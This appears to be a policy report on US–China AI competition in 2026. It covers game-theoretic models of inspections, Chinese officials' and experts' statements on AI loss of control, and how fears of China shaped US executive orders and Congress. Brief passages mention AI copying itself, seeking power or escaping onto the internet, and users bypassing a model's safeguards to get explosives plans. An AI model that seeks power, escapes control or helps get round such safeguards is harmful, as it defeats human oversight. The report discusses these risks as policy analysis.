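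Inspections are most useful in the assurance game, where neither side wants to cheat but each fears that the other will. They need only raise America's confidence in Chinese restraint above 44%. The threshold is lower in Katzke and Futerman's example, where mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. A country with those payoffs should hold back even if it thinks its rival is only 12% likely to do the same. The worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less reliable the inspections have to be.

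But without an agreement, they show, a government that fears superintelligence may build it anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the Chinese outcome equally bad whether China keeps control or loses it, they will choose the 10% risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would lead them to hold back.

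Agreements are easier to keep while AGI still seems far off. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Each country restrains itself but threatens to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat is a stronger deterrent when many rounds probably remain, because a country that cheats when AGI is close may win before the punishment matters. Fast AI progress also gives inspectors less time to find a secret project.

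Inspectors may also learn too much. A government might accept a check on its training runs but not one that exposed its military systems, and Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control to this problem. They think superintelligence is easier to monitor than most AI, because it would need the very largest data centres, which countries could keep separate from their military computing. That is less convincing when companies also use those data centres for commercial models. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make data-centre inspections much less useful.

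A country that is behind may want something in return for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a bargain in which the trailing country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the bargain. Amodei's plan offers China much less than such a bargain would.

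## What Chinese officials, companies, experts and the public say about AI risk

A few people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party would decide whether China joined an AI slowdown, and their discussions are private. The best evidence of their views is what the government makes Chinese developers do. Official documents come next, because lower officials have to act on them. Speeches are weaker evidence, since leaders often write them partly for foreign listeners. Surveys are weaker still, because they mostly cover people with little power over the decision.

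### The state

Chinese developers must pass tests before they release a model to the public, but many of the test questions concern subjects the Communist Party finds sensitive. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Beijing has so far seen model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". One of their examples is a safety benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry. Its "content safety" category covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies.

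Xiaomeng Lu, a China specialist at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in DigiChina's *Forum* that China imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build their products on. The binding rules therefore show that Beijing will delay its own companies when it sees a danger to the party, but not that it would do so to avoid losing control of an AI.

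China's official guidance goes further than its binding rules. In September 2024, a national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version followed a year later. The framework is not legally binding, but Chinese regulators have often turned such guidance into technical standards.

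On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time. In the speech, which China Daily printed as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he said that AI must stay "always under human control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised loss of control before the Politburo, the party's leadership body, but as a risk of future technologies in general.

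It is harder to tell what Xi meant. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks that Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" may reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the party's top theory journal, published the day before, gave human control a wider meaning that included preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati isn't convinced that Chinese leaders share the main fear of many Western safety researchers, that a very capable AI might pursue goals its makers never intended.

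Lu still sees a real change. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in a list of other topics, but this time Xi gave it a prominent place, as he had a few days earlier at a national science conference. Lu thinks this is because the dangers of the most advanced models seemed remote to Beijing while Chinese models lagged, and seem less remote now that Chinese models are near the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the shift is sincere or opportunistic.

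Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects tighter regulation to follow, with more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Such rules would be much better evidence than the speech. A test for dangerous abilities could keep a powerful model from being released even if it met every political requirement. The present tests were not designed to do that.

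Xi also argued for faster AI development. He praised open source, wanted AI used throughout industry, and valued China's core "smart economy" at a trillion yuan or more. The Heritage Foundation said he had ordered "full-speed ahead", which captures this part of his message, but Xi himself used the image of a horse that "gallops with both speed and stability".

### Proposals for the rest of the world

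China has made an international proposal on AI almost every year since 2023, when Xi put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2024 China proposed a plan to help other countries build their AI skills, and in 2025 it proposed a wider action plan. In his July speech, Xi announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system.

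Wong and Fedasiuk see the earlier proposals as a campaign for influence and markets. A country that writes the standards makes it easier for its companies to sell abroad. If other governments adopted Chinese rules on what a model may say, American companies would face extra costs and awkward political choices, while Chinese companies would already comply. Wong and Fedasiuk think Beijing can gain diplomatically even where its engagement is mostly for show, and they want Washington to take part in the negotiations instead of leaving them to China.

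Most of what Xi offered in July fits this reading. Training courses and weather warnings build goodwill, but they do nothing to stop a developer from losing control of a frontier model. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, mostly developing ones. None of the offers Xi listed would limit what Chinese companies may build.

However, a government can seek influence and also fear the technology. Chinese officials would find it hard to present their country as a responsible AI power if a Chinese model caused a disaster, so their campaign abroad gives them another reason to care about safety at home. The campaign also makes them less likely to accept limits written in Washington. In the passage where Xi demanded human control, he also asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that plainly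 covers American chip controls.

### Companies

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about how their systems work. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, had gone further that May at an international summit in Seoul. Along with Western developers, it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below thresholds set in advance.

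At least one leading Chinese developer, Z.ai, has said in writing that it would stop under certain conditions. Nobody can enforce the promise, and there is little reason to rely on it, because Z.ai went on to release GLM-5.3 in 2026 with the weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues found.

Chinese developers have published some safety tests of their own. In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek rated the built-in safety of its R1 model, whose weights anyone could already download, as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek acknowledged that users who bypassed the safeguards could obtain dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability made those plans more workable.

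The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader set of tests in July 2025. It checked Chinese and American models for abilities such as hacking and helping with biological weapons, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", the level of danger it considered intolerable. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the tests show that a Chinese laboratory can run this kind of evaluation, which any agreement on testing would require.

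The heads of these companies talk more about building very powerful AI than about its dangers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and he expected it within his lifetime. He said DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final aim was superintelligence able to improve itself. If Chinese companies have such aims, it is risky to assume that China wants AI only for its factories, even if its government's plans are mostly about that.

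Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but negative about what it could do to society. He expected AI to threaten many jobs within five to ten years and thought it might take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. These worries about unemployment and upheaval don't amount to a call for slower research.

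DigiChina quotes Schaefer as saying that frontier models are expensive to train, which tempts companies to keep the weights private and charge for access. A company that runs its model on its own computers can also update the safeguards or cut off a dangerous user, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. Press reports in the summer suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models. Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared the models or wanted to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

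### Experts

Some of the clearest calls for limits on AI have come from Chinese scientists. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and signed a statement proposing red lines for AI. The Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A country that enforced that limit would have to control the automated AI research that now worries American developers.

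The people who sign such statements are not a random sample of Chinese researchers. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, regularly surveys the field in *State of AI Safety in China*. The surveys track research papers, policies and company practices, so they measure activity better than belief. The 2025 edition found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier model safety had more than doubled in a year. That is good evidence of growing interest, although AI research of every kind was growing quickly, and some safety work helps companies make more reliable products.

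Much of the discussion in China is about how to control AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in practice. At the World AI Conference, Samm Sacks heard speakers ask whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to retirement. With a register of robots, officials may know which company to blame for an accident, but the register would not help much with a model that had escaped onto the internet.

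Other experts distrust the warnings. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at a research institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Dario Amodei. Liu said that technology companies have a strong incentive to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a company whose product decides the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", with a higher valuation and fewer competitors. But Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously. The Global Times is a state newspaper that chooses whom it quotes, so its articles are a better guide to which arguments Beijing finds useful than to what most Chinese experts think.

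### The public

The polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,685 adults in 32 countries in spring 2024. In China, 83% said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The public relations firm Edelman surveyed more than 33,000 people in 28 countries for its 2025 report on trust and found that 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

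The gap is far too large to be due to chance, since each survey had about a thousand respondents or more in each of the two countries. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population, and such people may gain more from AI. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Both polls predate the models and incidents of 2026.

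Neither result means that Chinese people oppose rules. People can like AI and still want it regulated, and Chinese users may like it partly because the products they use have already passed government tests. A study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, published in 2025, asked 48,340 people in 47 countries, including China, about regulation directly. Across all the countries, 70% thought that AI needed regulation.

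Public opinion would have less influence on a decision to slow AI development in China than in America, where a majority already supports a moratorium on data centres. Chinese citizens can't vote out a government that ignores them. But the Communist Party watches for public anger, and large job losses or a serious accident could make it more cautious.

### Beijing's response to the September proposals

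Amodei published his case for pacing AI development on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown that weekend. Journalists have since conflated several Chinese statements from that month, although they were not all responses to the same thing.

| Date | Who spoke | About what | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce Ministry | American accusations of distillation | America seeks "technological hegemony" |
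| 13 September | Global Times editorial | Amodei's essay | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" |
| 14 September | Foreign Ministry | The calls for a slowdown | "Fear-mongering" harms global AI governance |
| 16 September | Commentators in the Global Times | The American debate | Both sides want to contain China |

Stan presented the Commerce Ministry's remark about hegemony as a reply to Amodei's essay, but the ministry made it three days before the essay came out. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson was defending distillation as a normal practice that American companies use too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. In the same statement, the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI risks, on the basis of equality and mutual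 benefit.

Responding to the slowdown calls, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down. Guo may have objected to the portrayal of China as a threat at least as much as to the portrayal of AI as one. Although the English wording sounds like a dismissal of AI risk, the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), refers to spreading "threat narratives" of various kinds, and Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

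The state newspaper and its commentators made the charge of containment. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecommunications, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Amodei had written that his measures could widen it "significantly over the next 3-5 years". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a similar question from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society: if America wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

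Some commentators would probably have objected to any American position. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts said that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both wanted to hold China back. Because they objected to both positions on the same grounds, their comments are weak evidence of how they would judge a different policy. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, did argue that a leader struggling to keep its lead will want "everyone else to slow down", an argument that would apply to almost any slowdown.

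The American government also rejected the idea. On the day Guo spoke, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. According to Forlini, Trump later told an audience by telephone that nothing Amodei had said "will stop our progress". Chinese leaders were therefore responding to the heads of private American companies and never had to answer an offer from the American government.

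### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that the second round never took place after Trump returned to office. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume official talks.

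Each side told its own public that the other wanted talks out of weakness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media said Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. Bessent hoped above all to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments can support that aim without slowing their own developers.

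Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a November meeting on AI risks and benefits, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The official Chinese summary in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also lists both. Neither government announced limits on training, a shared test for dangerous models or inspections. Before the summit, the analyst Paul Triolo told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. Triolo thought an agreement was a long way off because the two countries had no common view of which models to test, or how.

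The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that the term was simply to replace "artificial intelligence", so its use doesn't mean that they discussed AI far more capable than people. Xinhua's summary kept the old term. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said again that AI must develop under human control.

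### "Development is paramount"

Leading Chinese advisers discussed the pace of AI at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays about it. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report of 3 December.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it "simply because of one concern or another". His refusal was broader than the Foreign Ministry's because his objection, as Faisal reports it, was not about chips or American hegemony and so would apply to a fair plan as well.

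But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives. An AI that builds its successor might well do both, and the panellists agreed that developers were already dealing with AI that helps to improve itself. Taken literally, Gao's exception could cover much of what Amodei wants to slow down. Gao may have meant something narrower, and he didn't say who would decide which systems qualified.

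Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the speed of development, not a handful of company chiefs. He wanted AI companies to meet strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation, a comparison Amodei had made in June. An aircraft maker can work as fast as it likes, but its aircraft can't carry passengers until the regulator approves them. Gong's approach could therefore still cause long delays if nobody knew how to make an AI system meet the requirements.

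Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet who moderated the panel, was more cautious. He warned that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. If so, a rule that applies only to dangerous systems may take effect too late, because the developer will discover the danger only after building the system. This is one of the main arguments for pacing. Gao, Gong and Xue influence official thinking, but none was announcing policy.

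### Would China accept an equal slowdown?

Xi's warnings about loss of control are compatible with Gao's refusal to slow down. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous but that careful engineering, government tests and emergency plans will deal with the danger. Trump's advisers reason similarly when they support tests of new models but oppose a pause. A Chinese leader could also want a slowdown but reject one that left China further behind.

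The plan on offer in September would probably have widened the gap between the two countries, because America would have tightened its chip controls while both slowed down equally, as Amodei proposed. Beijing's refusal of such terms is weak evidence of how it would respond to a plan that slowed both countries equally but left the chip controls unchanged or relaxed them.

An equal slowdown would still preserve the American lead, which was Ma's complaint. China might therefore demand something in return, most obviously more chips. The Fudan analysis calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. But Washington has already found that Beijing won't accept chips on just any terms. In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, or some 750,000 in all. The conditions included a payment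 to the American government and testing in the United States, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Nvidia had delivered none by late May.

The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is the closest Beijing has come to accepting a limit on AI that applies equally to China and the United States. China agreed to it while American chip controls were in force, so the controls don't rule out every limit. But the statement was easy to accept because neither government wanted to let AI control its nuclear weapons, while a slowdown in AI development would require both to give up something they want.

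On this evidence, an American who would support a pause only if China was likely to join has no good reason to support one yet. There is a better case for Washington proposing a limited measure with the same terms for both countries, such as a shared test for models that can improve themselves. A Chinese refusal would be real evidence that China won't slow down, and if China accepted, inspectors could check whether both countries complied.

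### How quickly attitudes could change

Chinese policy on AI can change within months. In 2023 regulators took only three months to soften their draft rules on generative AI. Xi first publicly voiced concern about losing control of AI less than a year ago. If Lu is right that Beijing worries more as Chinese models approach the frontier, that concern should grow as the models improve. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security has already called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

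An accident with a Chinese model would probably change minds faster than any foreign essay, because officials could not dismiss it as an American marketing ploy. But it might reduce cooperation if Beijing blamed American sabotage or hid what had happened. The new incident channel would be most useful in this case, if officials were willing to use it.

Openness to talks can disappear just as quickly. A change of American president stopped the first AI dialogue after one meeting. The new dialogue is closely tied to trade. Bessent, who leads the economic negotiations, also speaks for America on AI. Li (2026) reports in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* that China's Commerce Ministry listed the arrangement for the dialogue among ten results of the trade talks. The trade truce that the leaders extended in September runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, or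 if Washington imposes sanctions over distillation, the AI talks could easily stop again.

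## Has the objection stopped American regulation?

The objection that regulating AI gives China an advantage has helped delay and weaken federal rules, but it didn't stop California, New York or Illinois from passing their own. Its influence is hard to measure because politicians who cite China usually have other reasons too. The objection stopped a rule only if the decision-maker believed it and would otherwise have let the rule through.

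### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans used the objection to push for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House put into Trump's tax-and-spending bill. Senate rules let such a bill pass with 50 votes instead of the usual 60, but only if its provisions directly affect the budget. Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States would get a share of a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*.

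Supporters of the ban talked openly about China. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said that America was in a race and that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Another group, the American Innovators Network, lobbied Senate offices and used targeted emails, calls and texts.

The opposition united Democrats with some of the Senate's most conservative Republicans. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin joined Marsha Blackburn against the ban. Most of the 47 Democrats opposed it, so only a handful of Republicans had to defect. The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigned against the ban, listed other opponents in *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*. They included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers from both parties, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and evangelical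 organisations.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban, but fewer senators had opposed it from the start. Even Cruz voted to remove it, presumably because he knew he had lost.

Most of the opponents' arguments had nothing to do with China. Texas had just passed its own AI law, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, called the ban "federal overreach" that would block protections against AI-made child pornography. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, objected that Congress would stop the states from acting while doing nothing itself.

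A senator could believe everything Cruz said about China and still vote to protect broadband money for rural voters. The defeat therefore shows that the objection couldn't outweigh states' rights, child safety and federal funding together, but not that senators thought it was wrong.

### The states go ahead

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 less than three months later, despite the warnings from Cruz and two Trump officials. In 2024 he had vetoed the stricter SB 1047, whose opponents had also warned about China. But in his veto message he mainly objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and training cost rather than how people used them, so the veto isn't clear evidence that the China objection worked. SB 53 was easier to sign because lobbying had already weakened it.

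After the Senate refused to curtail state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order in December 2025. Semafor describes the order as a threat to states that pass "unwelcome" laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Parekh notes that states run by both parties kept regulating AI.

The biggest AI companies, which had joined the administration in asking for one federal standard, then stopped resisting state laws. In May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. By then the state laws on frontier models had begun to resemble each other, so a company could comply with all of them by doing much the same work. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called this "reverse federalism," in which similar laws in enough big states would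 in effect create a national standard. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the White House had approved OpenAI's pursuit of this approach.

For frontier developers, this resolved much of the complaint about fifty different state rulebooks. It also made the objection harder to use against these laws, since two of the companies it was supposed to protect were asking for them. But they were asking for light rules, so their support is little evidence that a state could pass a licensing law or that the companies would accept one.

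### The order Trump cancelled

On his first day back in office, Trump scrapped an order by President Biden that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. By the spring of 2026 his own officials were writing a new one, partly because they were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find security holes.

*AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), describes the draft from a leaked copy. Most of the draft concerned the government's own defences. It told agencies to secure federal networks and hire more cybersecurity staff. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which companies and the government would find and fix software vulnerabilities together.

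One section of the draft order let developers ask the government whether a new AI model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", a threshold that the National Security Agency would set with classified tests. The developer could then give officials and selected partners up to 90 days' access before release, so that they could use the model to find and fix weaknesses. Taking part was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out using the section to create compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department already had agreements with leading developers to test models before release, so the order would mostly have extended an existing arrangement.

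The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on Thursday 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He also talked about the jobs AI was bringing and said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Dang and Quaggin in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*.

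It is less certain who persuaded him, but the evidence is strongest for David Sacks. Politico and other outlets reported that Sacks called Trump that morning without White House staff knowing, and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt America in the race with China. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* adds that officials had thought Sacks supported the order until the night before, when he began to worry that a voluntary review could later become compulsory. These accounts rely on unnamed sources but broadly agree, and Sacks makes the same arguments in public.

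The evidence that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg swayed Trump is weaker. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from both men, along with Sacks's, convinced Trump not to sign. Musk called this false and said that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but doesn't establish whether Musk and Zuckerberg did so before he decided. Semafor's sources said that industry figures had won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, which could be true even if the two men's calls came too late to matter.

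Trump may have had other reasons. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". If so, China may have been the public justification for a decision he would have made anyway. People in the industry also had practical complaints. One asked why the Treasury should lead on software vulnerabilities, which other agencies normally handle. Another question was whether a developer that gave its model to the American government could still share it with allied countries for their own safety tests.

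OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, while other companies had pushed to shorten the access period from 90 days to 14. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a 90-day wait would be a real drawback, and cited Neil Chilson's point that developers had recently released six models in three months, which could have left the government with several to test at once. But they thought cancelling the order would backfire, because officials would still get access to models, on private terms that varied from case to case. Like Scott Alexander, they also feared that a serious incident would then bring much harsher rules.

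### The order he signed

Trump signed the new version, with its 30-day test, on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter period, kept the programme voluntary when some officials wanted it compulsory, and limited it to advanced models.

Axios also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the clause against compulsory licensing. But that clause was already in the May draft, word for word. They may have secured it earlier, but they can't have won it by having the ceremony cancelled. The May programme was also voluntary. Opponents' clearest gain was therefore a testing period that was 60 days shorter.

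The order was also a victory for people who wanted more oversight. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The headline of Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, makes the change sound larger than the comparison with the May draft suggests, but it is fair if measured from January 2025, when Trump scrapped Biden's order.

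This is the best-documented case in which the objection changed a federal rule. It probably delayed a voluntary programme by twelve days and helped to shorten the test. Companies' commercial interest in releasing models sooner may also have contributed to the shorter test.

The objection may have had a larger effect in keeping the White House from ever seriously proposing mandatory testing. Days before the May ceremony, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's supporters urged him to make testing mandatory. According to the headline of *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), much of Trump's political movement favours AI regulation. Yet testing was voluntary in both versions of the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that this administration would go no further than voluntary testing, which they thought should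 have been the minimum.

The administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier AI companies, but that stalled too, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Orders stall for many reasons, though, and it would be a mistake to attribute every stalled order to the objection that regulation is a gift to China.

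### Congress in September

In September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed slowing AI development. With the House about to leave Washington until early November, a group of Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session until it passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development.

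Johnson refused, and China was one of his main reasons. The headline of Murphy (2026), *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, quotes him as saying "China will overlap us" in a CNN interview on 13 September. Two days later he rejected a moratorium for the same reason and told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

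Johnson had other reasons too. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports him saying that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress understood the technology less well than the companies did. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". The Democrats asking him to act conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI. With no agreed bill and an election weeks away, Congress might well have done nothing even if China had no AI industry.

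Johnson's remarks also show how an argument against one rule can end up protecting companies from others. He cited competition with China mainly to oppose a moratorium, and the argument is strong there. But he also said that AI needed independent auditors and transparency. Neither would reduce the American lead much, and he could have supported a law requiring both without changing his views.

Someone can fear losing to China and still want the government to test AI models, as Bessent evidently does. He helped to revive the testing order in the spring. On 9 September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). A week later he indicated that America was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

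By then, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The public outcome was a voluntary one-page accord on "super intelligence", as the administration now called AI. Company leaders agreed to it at a White House lunch on 29 September. The accord calls for four layers of safety controls from developers but sets no penalties or timeline.

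*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg drafted the accord. The idea came from a conversation with Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it wasn't meant to be the only thing the industry ever did.

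House Speaker Mike Johnson described the goal as a balance between AI's benefits, safety and "maintaining our edge over China" (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). Trump issued another executive order that day. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

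The accord suited people who objected that regulation would hand China an advantage, because it didn't force any developer to wait. But it also suited companies that wanted to avoid a law, and a Congress that couldn't agree on one. Concern about China was only one of several reasons for preferring it.

### What Americans think

Most Americans want AI rules, and few expect AI to do the country much good. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 58% of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania poll from May 2026 in which 17% believed AI would have a positive impact on the United States over the next decade.

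A 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China, came closer to testing the objection because respondents had to choose between safety rules and speed. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

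That result counts against the idea that Americans support rules only because they haven't considered the drawbacks. But respondents weren't asked whether they would accept slower development if it let China take the lead. "Rules for AI safety" is also an attractive phrase, and people who support such rules in general might still reject a particular licensing law.

Researchers could test whether the objection persuades people by describing the same rule to everyone but telling a randomly chosen half that it might help China overtake the United States. Any difference in support between the two groups would show the warning's effect. Since voters usually hear both sides, a third group could read the warning with a reply, such as the fact that China tests its own models before release. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a testing or licensing rule, so it is unknown how many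 people the objection persuades.

The November 2026 midterm elections are weaker evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Parekh reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in several states, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The White House then called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang, a decision that the headline of Rowe (2026) linked to "anti-AI" election results. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having any view on frontier models. The results show that candidates could promise restrictions and win, but not that voters had considered and rejected the argument about China.

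### President, Congress and public

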